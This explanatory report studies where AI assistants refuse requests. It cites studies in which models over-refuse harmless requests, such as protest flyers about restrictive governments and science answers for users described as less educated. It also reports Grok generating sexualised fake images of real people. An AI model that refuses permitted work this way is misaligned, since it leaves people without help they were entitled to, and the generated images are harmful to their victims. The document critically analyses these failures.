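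Speakers of languages with little training data may get more cautious answers. Lipphardt and colleagues put the same sensitive statements and questions to 15 models in 13 languages. Zulu had the highest share of soft moderation, at 24.9% of replies, compared with 14.3% in German. German had the most hard refusals, at 13.3%, which is 6.7 percentage points more than English. The overall figures imply a hard refusal rate of about 9% in Zulu.

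Many of the prompts were harmful, including one that asked how to bully someone into suicide, so these rates don't measure wrongful refusal. The researchers also counted disagreement with a hateful statement as soft moderation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, rejected a claim that gay people are a burden to society and explained why, which most people would call a good answer. The Zulu figure therefore shows that models responded differently in Zulu, but not that they withheld help from a quarter of Zulu speakers.

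Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models are overcautious in Zulu either because they were trained on so little of it or because software splits harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones. The Swahili result counts against a simple rule that less training data means more refusals, although the two studies used different models and very different prompts.

The researchers also varied the country from which they sent each prompt. Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with a global average of 29.8%. That may be because the OpenAI and Google models in the study weren't available there, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model, was. But rates also varied by country within a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies to statements about German politics when the prompts came from India, about 35% when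 they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. The researchers didn't repeat each query, so some of that variation could be chance.

The language of a question can also change the answer without causing a refusal, and a count of refusals would not show this difference. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered one, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on how you define democracy.

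### Attacks on different groups

Refusal is the right response to a harmful request, so a model that refuses less often when the request targets a particular group protects that group less. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 32,800 matched prompts, made by inserting each of 41 group names into 800 harmful requests. In one pair, a model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but listed several about French people.

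| Characteristic | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian and French |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

The table averages the results across the models. All three refused attacks on Jews and Muslims more often than attacks on other religious groups and, among sexual orientations, refused attacks on heterosexual people least often. The main exception was GPT-4o, which showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

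The ranking doesn't exactly follow a group's power or size, since Taoists were the least protected religious group. The ranking may reflect which prejudices appear most often in the examples developers use to teach refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy observed only the models' answers, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

Facebook's software showed almost the reverse pattern in 2020, deleting "white trash" more often than slurs against Black people. The three models' refusal patterns are closer to the plan that Facebook's researchers proposed and its executives rejected. Still, a model that writes an attack on French people has failed, even if it would have refused the same attack on Mexicans. Designers should make the model refuse both attacks without lowering protection for the better-protected group.

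Models may also refuse more harmless requests about the groups they protect most from attacks. GPT-5.2 seems to have refused innocuous sentence openings most often when they mentioned Black, Asian or Jewish people, and Jews were also the religious group that the other three models were least willing to attack. A likely explanation is that models learn to associate a group's name with abuse, but no one ran both tests on the same model.

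Refusal rates can also differ by the race of the person in a photograph. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models that interpret images declined to describe a pictured person. Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, usually saying that people shouldn't be judged by appearance. That can be a good reason to refuse, but it applies equally to every race. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

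### Criticism of different governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board, tested ten AI models from six companies for refusals in March 2026. It covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address.

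Two of the requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. These are averages across models that differed widely, as the figures for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
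| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against President Donald Trump and another against King Charles III in all five attempts, but refused all five times for the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia and for the king of Thailand. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta all had this gap, so a Chinese company's deference to its own government can't be the only explanation. The reasons models gave for refusing were not always reliable, because some cited general policies against criticising leaders that they didn't apply elsewhere.

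Local law doesn't fully explain which requests the models refused. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. The models may have been reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training data, which only partly overlaps with what the law restricts. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause.

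The models might also have had a good reason to be careful. The flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country, so the user could have been there and faced prison for handing out the flyer. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, and some mentioned the danger. But they could have addressed that risk by warning the user and still writing the flyer. The danger is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick, which the user might not plan to publish.

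The overall gap in refusals appeared only in requests to write criticism. When researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, the models together refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places, although two models had sizeable gaps in opposite directions. The models refused 94% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities in permissive places and 92% in restrictive ones. Although the overall refusal rate for opinions was the same, the opinions the models did give differed. They were more likely to tell the user to support a permissive government than a restrictive one. They were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one.

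The 14% and 34% might not hold for other countries or other wording, because the researchers chose the ten places deliberately and used only two requests for criticism. The test also bypassed the companies' own apps, which may add instructions or filters. Within these limits the evidence is good. The requests differed only in the place and the target, the researchers repeated each one five times, and their automatic count of refusals agreed with human judgement 97% of the time.

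### How much this resembles the platforms' record

Like platform moderation systems, AI assistants react more to what a text mentions than to what it does. GPT-5.2 refused requests in English but none in Swahili, which suggests that it is sensitive to particular words, as were the early toxicity classifiers that penalised "I am a gay man". Nobody outside OpenAI can check what examples the model learned from, so the cause might be different.

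Refusing requests because of their subject can also burden one group of users, even when the model has no information about who they are, much as Facebook's 2017 rules burdened people who wrote about racism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can refuse to write a flyer against Thailand's king without being told that the user is Thai, but Thai people are more likely than others to want one. This kind of refusal is the closest match to disparate impact in the research on assistants.

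The comparison with platform moderation is weakest for dialect. No test of a finished assistant has found a gap in refusals like the one Sap and colleagues measured in tweet classifiers, and the main attempt used one sentence of imitation African American English (AAE). An assistant might still misunderstand AAE or answer it badly, but there isn't enough evidence to say it refuses AAE speakers more often.

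The differences between models are also unusually large. GPT-4 showed no sign of refusing less-educated users as Claude 3 Opus did, Qwen 3 completed all the fragments, while Gemma 3 sometimes didn't, and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer. At least for harmless requests like these, a developer can't easily argue that unequal refusals are unavoidable in a capable model. A low refusal rate would not be a strength if the requests were harmful.

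The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on ordinary use. Haimson and colleagues asked people which of their posts had been removed, but the experiments on assistants used imaginary users and prompts chosen by researchers. How much a disparity matters depends on how often people make the affected request. If one in every thousand requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were for criticism of a restrictive government, refusing 59% of them rather than 16% would add only about four refusals per 10,000 requests. The model's overall refusal rate would barely change, but all of the extra refusals would fall on people trying to criticise governments that punish their critics.

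## How does refusing a request differ from removing a post?

A platform removes a post after someone has published it. An assistant usually refuses in private, before it has written anything, and the user can try again within seconds. Some of these differences make a wrongful refusal less serious than a wrongful removal, while others make it harder to notice or escape. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compared generative AI with social media feature by feature and concluded that the analogy is imperfect but that, for regulation, most of the differences are of degree, not kind.

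### Whose words, and who would have read them

Removing a post takes down something a user has already written and published, as Facebook did when it deleted Didi Delgado's post about racism. An assistant that declines to write a limerick withholds text that would have been the developer's product. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) similarly distinguishes platform moderation, which mostly concerns what users may post, from disputes about chatbots, which centre on what the company tells the user. On this view, a wrongful refusal is a smaller wrong than a wrongful removal, because the user can still say the same thing elsewhere.

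That argument is more convincing for a factual question than for a request to help with the user's own speech. Someone who asks for a protest flyer has already decided what to protest against and will hand it out in person. If the model refuses, a confident writer loses a few minutes, but someone who struggles to write in the flyer's language may end up without one.

Privacy also weakens the case for refusing offensive language. Caroline De Cock, a policy consultant, argues in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that using a chatbot can be like jotting ideas in a notebook, and that companies should keep stricter rules for public content. A reclaimed slur in a private answer reaches only the person who asked for it, while a stranger might see it on a platform and take it as an attack. But privacy doesn't prevent harm from what the user does next, such as posting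 a fake sexual image of a classmate.

Some models already seem more reluctant to help with public writing. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models a total of 512 lawful but controversial prompts. All except DeepSeek's were more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts. The researchers suggest that the models may be more sensitive to requests for writing aimed at a wide public. If so, the extra caution affects people who want to take part in a public argument.

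### Deciding before the text exists

A moderator can read the post, but an assistant has to predict what its answer will contain and what the user will do with it, often from a request of one or two sentences.

An assistant also has less evidence about behaviour than a platform does. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team describes how platforms learned to watch the speed and pattern of resharing, because people could easily disguise words. A conversation between one user and one assistant has no resharing to watch. Developers can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they depend more on the text itself, and relying on text led classifiers to misjudge African American English (AAE) and reclaimed slurs. Unlike a classifier, however, an assistant can ask the user a question before deciding.

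When the harm is serious, refusal has an advantage over removal because it can prevent the harmful text or image from existing, while a platform often removes a post after people have seen it. Just Security makes this point about Grok, the assistant built into X, which generated sexualised fake images of real people, including minors. Detecting the images, deleting them and punishing the user would not have addressed the main problem, which was that Grok generated them at all.

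### Trying again

A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request at once. Someone whose post is removed from a platform may also lose access to their account, as Delgado did for a week. This difference makes a wrongful refusal less harmful on average than a wrongful removal, but it doesn't help everyone equally.

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 harmless requests, and an assistant wrongly refuses 50 from each. Everyone who gets a refusal tries once more. People in the first group write easily in the formal English that the model handles best, and 80% of their second attempts succeed, compared with 40% in the second group. The first group ends up with 10 unanswered requests and the second with 30. A developer who counted only first attempts would report the same 5% refusal rate for both groups.

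Rephrasing a refused request successfully depends partly on knowing what led the model to refuse. A nurse might think to add "for patient safety training", while a worried parent asking the same question in everyday words might not. People with bad intentions can learn to add such phrases too, so a refusal that a few extra words can undo prevents less harm than it seems to.

### One model behind many products

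When Facebook removed a post by mistake, the same post on Twitter was unaffected. An assistant's mistakes can spread further because a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a creative writing app may all run on the same model. Anthropic alone had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. The Oversight Board points out that businesses building on a model can add their own policies but may find it much harder to override a restriction inside the model.

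Trying another service after a wrongful refusal helps only if that service makes different mistakes. If two unrelated services each wrongly refused 3% of requests at random, both would wrongly refuse the same request about once in 1,100 times. If both used the same model and it always refused the same requests, this would happen 3% of the time, or about 33 times as often.

*Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" as platforms adapt a few large models to moderate posts. Marlena Wisniak, the report's main author, told Hendrix in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025) that if Meta's Llama treated pro-Palestinian content as terrorist content, every platform using Llama would make the same mistake unless it retrained the model on that point.

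Models don't all refuse the same requests. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote the kinds of protest flyer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. A user could get the flyer by switching models, but only if they knew which model each product uses. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every product that adopts the new version.

### Who notices

When a platform removes a post, followers can notice and the author can complain in public. Outside the company, usually only the user sees a refusal. The user can save it, but can't see whether someone who worded the request differently got an answer. Appel adds that a model may respond without giving the requested help or explaining why, so even the user may not recognise a refusal. These differences make mistaken refusals harder to notice and correct than mistaken removals.

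Outsiders have to test a model to find out whether its refusals have changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. It detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced: GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September.

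Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time, but the researchers treat this as a lead to investigate, not as the cause. Few people ask an assistant to recite Wikipedia, so the test is better at detecting a change than at estimating how many users it affected.

### The cost of each mistake

An assistant that is unsure about a request can err by refusing someone harmless or by helping someone do harm. Let C_r be the loss from a wrongful refusal, C_h the loss from helping with harm, and p the probability that helping would lead to harm. Assume that the right decision causes no loss.

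Helping has an expected cost of p × C_h. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r. Refusal is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C_h is greater than (1 − p) × C_r, which rearranges to:

p > C_r / (C_r + C_h)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If helping with harm is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem that calls a friend "gloriously queer", and there is a 10% chance that the poem is meant to mock someone. A mocking poem could hurt its target, but the user could easily have written one without help. A wrongful refusal treats "queer" as a dirty word, when the user and the friend may both use it with pride. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should write the poem. Even if helping with mockery were four times worse, the assistant should refuse only when the chance of mockery is above 20%,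 so it should still write this poem.

Suppose a user asks which changes would make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and there is a 2% chance that the answer would help someone cause an outbreak. If the assistant's threshold for refusing is a 1% chance, it should refuse, even though 98% of the people who ask are harmless. An assistant can therefore be well designed even if a large share of its refusals are wrongful.

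An outbreak could be far more than 99 times worse than disappointing a student. If it were a million times worse, the threshold would be about one in a million, and an assistant that applied the rule carelessly might refuse to discuss viruses at all. C_h should therefore include only the harm that the answer adds. A textbook explanation of how vaccines work adds almost none, however frightening the disease. The formula also allows only full help or none, although a partial answer might reduce both the harm from answering and the harm from refusing.

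### One threshold, unequal refusals

Using the same threshold for everyone can produce unequal refusals if the model misjudges the risk of one group's requests. Imagine 10,000 requests in standard English and 10,000 in another dialect, with the same mix of real risks. The model refuses requests at a 1% risk threshold. Its estimates are correct for standard English but twice the real risk for the dialect.

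| Real risk | Requests in each group | Estimate and decision, standard English | Estimate and decision, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 0.1%, help | 0.2%, help |
| 0.6% | 900 | 0.6%, help | 1.2%, refuse |
| 2% | 100 | 2%, refuse | 4%, refuse |

The assistant refuses 100 requests in standard English and 1,000 in the dialect. About 98 of the first group and 993 of the second are harmless, so doubling the estimate multiplies wrongful refusals by about ten. The increase is this large because many requests are just below the threshold.

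The 900 additional refusals prevent about five harms and block about 895 harmless requests. The developer treats one harm as equal to 99 wrongful refusals, so preventing five justifies only about 495 wrongful refusals (535 without rounding), fewer than the 895 it makes. Raising the threshold for everyone would be a poor remedy, because the assistant would then also help with riskier requests in standard English. The developer needs to correct the risk estimates for the dialect instead.

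If the model underestimated the risk in a dialect instead, the same threshold would cause under-protection. C_r can also differ between groups. It is higher for people who can't easily rephrase or turn to another source, so a developer who calculated it from fluent users would set the threshold too low for everyone else.

### Who pays

Developers may refuse too often even when their estimates are right, because a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the user, while a harmful answer may get the developer sued. Suppose a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer that fully counted both would refuse when the chance of harm exceeded 1%. If it counted only a tenth of the damage from wrongful refusals, that threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

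American platforms have had less reason to be so cautious. Carozza and Nossel explain that Section 230, a federal law, generally shields them from liability for what users post, and that legal experts largely agree it will not protect AI companies in the same way. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone, who works for the free speech group FIRE, expects broad liability to make developers block their models from discussing whole subjects, starting with practical ones such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom.

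That prediction is plausible, but it isn't a complete argument against liability. Some of the lawsuits concern suicides, and a developer that never paid for such harm would have too little reason to prevent it. The arithmetic is a reason to give developers an incentive to avoid wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers, for example by measuring both with equal care.

### The case that the analogy misleads

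Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. They oppose a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some hidden ideological biases in AI systems as consumer deception. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that governments may not correct what they see as a biased mix of private speech. By this reasoning, a user has no more right to a poem from Claude than to a column in a newspaper.

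This is a serious objection to government control of refusals, but it applies to removals too. In *Moody*, the Court treated social media platforms' moderation choices as expression. Delgado had no constitutional right to keep a post on Facebook, but Facebook could still have written a better rule. A developer can likewise choose to reduce unequal refusals.

The law on AI output is also unsettled. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the court let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the case then settled, leaving the question undecided.

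A better objection is that AI could do much more harm than social media, which Appel notes some people believe. If so, a decade of moderating insults offers little guidance on how readily to refuse questions about pathogens. But that is a reason to lower the threshold for refusal on particular subjects, and a low threshold can make a biased estimate more damaging. In the dialect example, a threshold of 50% would have led to no refusals in either group.

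### The case that it holds

In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Étienne Brown argues that freedom of expression includes a right to seek and receive information, so restrictions on a chatbot can harm users even when they remain free to type whatever they like. Brown accepts that safety may justify some restrictions. If the right also requires governments to help keep citizens well informed, it may support regulating chatbots.

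The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) defends both developers' discretion over model output and users' right to receive it. The two are compatible in that document because its arguments are directed at the government. But they conflict when a developer refuses a lawful request, and constitutional law gives the user little help in that case.

The argument for holding developers to a higher standard is therefore mainly ethical. The Oversight Board bases it on United Nations principles under which all companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. In *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama base it on market power. They accept that AI providers may adopt restrictive policies, but argue that the policies of a few popular chatbots have an outsize effect on access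 to information.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against the Chinese or Saudi government. Australian law allows them to protest, but a model may be less likely to help with their flyers. The models in the Oversight Board's study refused 45% of requests for critical material about China.

The market-power argument has weakened since 2024 as models have become more willing to answer. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found in 2025 that most models now rarely refused outright, although Alibaba's remained restrictive. Someone who can choose among assistants depends less on any one company's policy. The argument still applies to a pupil or an employee who may use only the assistant that their school or firm has bought.

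## How much context should decide a refusal, and which context can be trusted?

An assistant needs enough context to tell what a request is for, and it needs stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. A request for a comedy scene full of friendly insults usually provides enough context by itself, but a request for help breaking into a computer network may not, even if the user describes their job in detail. Platforms faced the easier part of this problem first, when they banned slurs and then had to decide when people could quote or reclaim them.

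### Meta's exceptions for slurs

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs but lets people repeat one to condemn it or report on it. It also allows slurs that people use about themselves or "in an empowering way". Meta expects users to make their intent clear and may remove a post if they don't.

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word used to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, clearly stated that the post was meant to reclaim the power of these words. It also said that the author did not condone the words and had been abused with one of them.

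The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes five reviews of the post. Two users reported it within three hours, one for nudity or sexual activity and the other for sexual solicitation. One moderator took no action, but another removed the post as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Then someone reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it, and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal. All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic. Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to flag it for an internal team.

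The Board called the removal a clear error, but it couldn't establish the cause because Meta did not ask moderators to record their reasons. It suspected Meta's guidance, which was only in English and often relied on American English structures that may not suit Arabic. The lists of banned words may also have contributed. Meta keeps a separate list for each market, and this post fell under both the Arabic and the Maghreb lists. After the Board took the case, Meta dropped one of the words from the Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list. A moderator who starts from a banned word has to find a reason to leave the post up, and may not look for one when busy.

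Similar mistakes continued. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, a performer proudly described themselves with an anti-gay slur in the caption to a video of their show. Meta removed the post, which the performer relied on to get bookings, and restored it only after the Board asked. Both exceptions survived when Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. In April 2026 the Board still reported "repeated errors" in applying them, this time after Meta removed a Brazilian post honouring older lesbian couples.

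Two months later the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) described five more posts that Meta had wrongly removed. Each one required a different kind of context:

- In a Greek podcast, a drag queen used a slur to describe their own walk and clothes.
- A Turkish speaker filming in Berlin joked about shocking other Turks, and used a slur for themselves.
- An Ecuadorian greeted a friend as "my cholo". The word has been an insult to Indigenous and mestizo people, but in Ecuador it is often affectionate.
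- In an American rap battle, a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's earlier verse with "cracker" in place of the n-word.
- A Hindi video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the 19th century. "Chamar" has been a caste slur, but many Dalits now use it with pride, and here it was also the man's name.

When Meta explained why it had restored these posts, it cited the wording, the caption or local usage. It didn't need to check who had written the posts.

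The Board picks cases in which something went wrong, so its decisions can't establish how often moderators misapply the exceptions, but they do show that a sensible exception can fail for years after a company writes it. A developer could copy Meta's wording into a guard model's policy in a few minutes, but when *Policy Over Purpose* added to ShieldGemma's policy a line allowing reclaimed language, the model also became more lenient towards attacks.

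### Do members of a community agree?

If outsiders misread reclaimed slurs, one remedy is to ask people from the community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* had 21 people judge posts containing slurs used against their own communities. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (α), which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. An alpha of 0.80 counts as high.

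| Agreement (α) | Anti-gay slur | N-word | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report it, if a member wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a model report it, if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | -0.06 | 0.25 |

The overall figures seem to be averages across seven questions, some asking for fine distinctions, such as whether a reclaimed slur expressed pride or camaraderie. But the annotators also disagreed about the practical question of whether a model should report the post.

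Some of this disagreement came from missing context. One post joked about people who "want a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another considered nonsense. Personal history mattered too. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. A developer who recruited "LGBTQ annotators" to judge that word would have counted this interviewee as an insider, although the interviewee felt like an outsider.

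The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the participants knew far more about AI than most people do. Only six to nine of them judged each slur, without any training, and the researchers don't claim that the results generalize. Training might have raised agreement, but possibly by teaching everyone the researchers' own view.

Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, had a larger and more mixed group label 4,983 social media posts for a competition on detecting reclaimed slurs. The group was made up of 165 native speakers from inside and outside the LGBTQ community. Agreement on whether a term was reclaimed was 0.60 in Italian, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.16 in English. Italian may have been easier because some words almost always had the same label. One altered spelling of an anti-gay slur, for example, appeared only in reclaimed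 posts. Agreement therefore varies a great deal with the word and the language, so low agreement on three English slurs doesn't mean that people can never agree.

Community members are still valuable annotators because someone from Ecuador, for example, is more likely to recognise "my cholo" as a greeting. But it is a mistake to treat a three-to-two vote among them as the correct answer and train a model to reproduce it confidently. A platform has to choose, because a public post either stays up or comes down for everyone. An assistant usually writes for one person, so it can follow that person's preference about a word even when the community is divided.

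### Guessing who is speaking

The annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study judged the same posts much more harshly when they assumed an outsider had written them. A system that could tell who was speaking might therefore make fewer mistakes.

MultiPRIDE tested this idea. In one task, the 19 competing teams built systems that used only the text of a post. In another, for Italian and Spanish, the systems could also use the author's profile. Ferrando and colleagues expected the profiles to help, but scores were lower in the task with profiles in 15 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams blamed profiles that contained only remarks such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

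In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to predict whether each post's author belonged to the LGBTQ community, based on the post, the profile and the author's writing style. They then trained a second model to reproduce these predictions and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs.

In the team's own tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish. An ordinary classifier that read the same posts and profiles scored 0.90 and 0.67, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the competition, the team's best scores were 0.86 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, while the organisers' simple system scored 0.90 and 0.70.

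A single competition entry can't prove that identity is useless as a clue. The second model matched DeepSeek's guesses only about three-quarters of the time in Italian, and the guesses themselves may have been poor. But even a perfect guess about identity wouldn't be enough to show that a use was reclaimed, because members of the community also use these words neutrally or to criticise each other. DeepSeek placed about 40% of the authors in the community, while fewer than 20% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

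The system also made alarming mistakes, such as labeling an anti-gay slur as reclaimed in an Italian tweet whose author hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among the slur's targets. Tedeschini and Fasulo couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest that signals about the author may sometimes have outweighed plainly hostile words. If so, guessing an author's identity could lead a system to excuse attacks as well as protect jokes.

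Privacy is a stronger objection to inferring users' identity than accuracy is. The drag performer on Instagram chose to make their identity public, but most people who type a question into an assistant have not. Where the law punishes gay people, a company's record that a user is probably gay could put that user in danger if it leaked or a government demanded it. A more accurate predictor would make this problem worse. *IYKYK* opposes predicting authors' identity for moderation because doing so would support surveillance.

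Inferring identity from style also risks stereotyping, because the system will give more freedom to people whose writing fits its model of how gay people write. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge concerns about privacy, consent and stereotyping, and say that they used the guesses only to train their system, not to label individuals. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but a product that used such guesses to decide what to refuse would be acting on them for every user.

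Ignoring who wrote a post doesn't solve the problem either. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) used only the text, and its F1 score for finding posts with reclaimed language was 0.81 in Italian but 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. Unlike these classifiers, an assistant can also use what people tell it about the task.

### What an assistant can rely on

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules that nobody outside OpenAI can change rank highest, followed by instructions from operators, which OpenAI calls developers, and then those from users. Guidelines that context alone can override rank lowest. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

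OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same ranking. A user who asks for a "roast", a string of comic insults, should generally get one despite the default rule against abuse, but the limit on helping someone make a bomb should apply in every context. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August update to the rules without mentioning any change to the ranking.

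This rule is a good basis for handling reclaimed language because it lets an ordinary request change the default without asking who the user is. But Meta's exceptions were sensible too. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so the written rule is evidence of what the company wants, and only tests can establish how the models respond to users.

The ranking determines which instructions take priority, but an assistant must also judge which facts to believe. The most useful evidence is usually the request and the rest of the conversation. Someone who pastes in an abusive letter and asks for a translation has already shown why the answer needs to contain a slur. People can lie about their purpose, but the purpose they state also shapes what they receive. Someone who falsely claims to need a scene for a play will get dialogue written for the stage, which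 is poorly suited to harassing a neighbour.

The conversation a model sees may also be incomplete or altered. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. A playwright who explained the plot at the beginning could be refused two hours later because the model can no longer see the explanation. Operators who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface can insert replies that the model never wrote, so an earlier answer that appears to accept a dangerous request does not prove that the request is safe.

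An operator's instructions can supply context that users would otherwise have to repeat. A theatre company could say that its writing tool is for adult comedy, and a hospital could say that its staff will ask about overdoses. The operator has some reason to be truthful because it can lose its account with the developer. But a statement that "all our users are nurses" is only as reliable as the hospital's login checks. OpenAI notes that a model used this way can't tell whether there is a separate user.

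Operators can also be too strict. OpenAI gives them wide freedom on the theory that an overly restrictive product will lose customers. The risk of losing customers does little to protect a pupil who has to use the school's assistant.

An assistant can easily misuse remembered facts. OpenAI lets a user's history override guidelines, although in its own products personalisation may not override anything with more authority. A user who has often asked for bawdy sketches may reasonably get a bawdier one without asking again. But a memory can be out of date or come from someone else who uses the same account. And if an assistant remembers that a user is gay and starts using reclaimed slurs unprompted, anyone looking at the screen may learn something the user had not told them.

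An assistant should never withhold ordinary information because it remembers who someone is, in the way that Claude 3 Opus withheld science answers from users described as less educated. It would be safer to use remembered preferences about the work and ignore remembered identity unless the user brings it up.

An unverified claim about oneself is weaker evidence than any of these, because anyone can make one. It still deserves some weight when little depends on it. If someone who says they are a nurse asks about the normal dose of a common painkiller, the assistant can answer whether or not the claim is true, since the same information is on the packet. Stating an identity can also make a refusal more likely. Gemma 3 gave more soft refusals to users with a biography, and more to the Black user than to the white one.

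With verified access, a provider checks a user's claim instead of taking it on trust. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of access to its Daybreak service for approved cyber defenders, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The lower level, Daybreak Blue, covers most defensive security work, including finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI restricts the service to explicitly authorised work. This check establishes who holds the account, but it can't guarantee what that person will do or prevent someone from stealing the password.

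### A drag comedy scene

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant for two minutes of dialogue between drag queens in a dressing room. The characters have been friends for years, they insult each other before every show, and the user wants them to use a reclaimed anti-gay slur.

The request contains nearly everything the assistant needs to decide. Both speakers are fictional, belong to the group the slur targets, and are fond of each other. Their insults are the kind of mock impoliteness that Perspective scored as toxic, and OpenAI's pirate and roast examples suggest that the assistant should write the scene.

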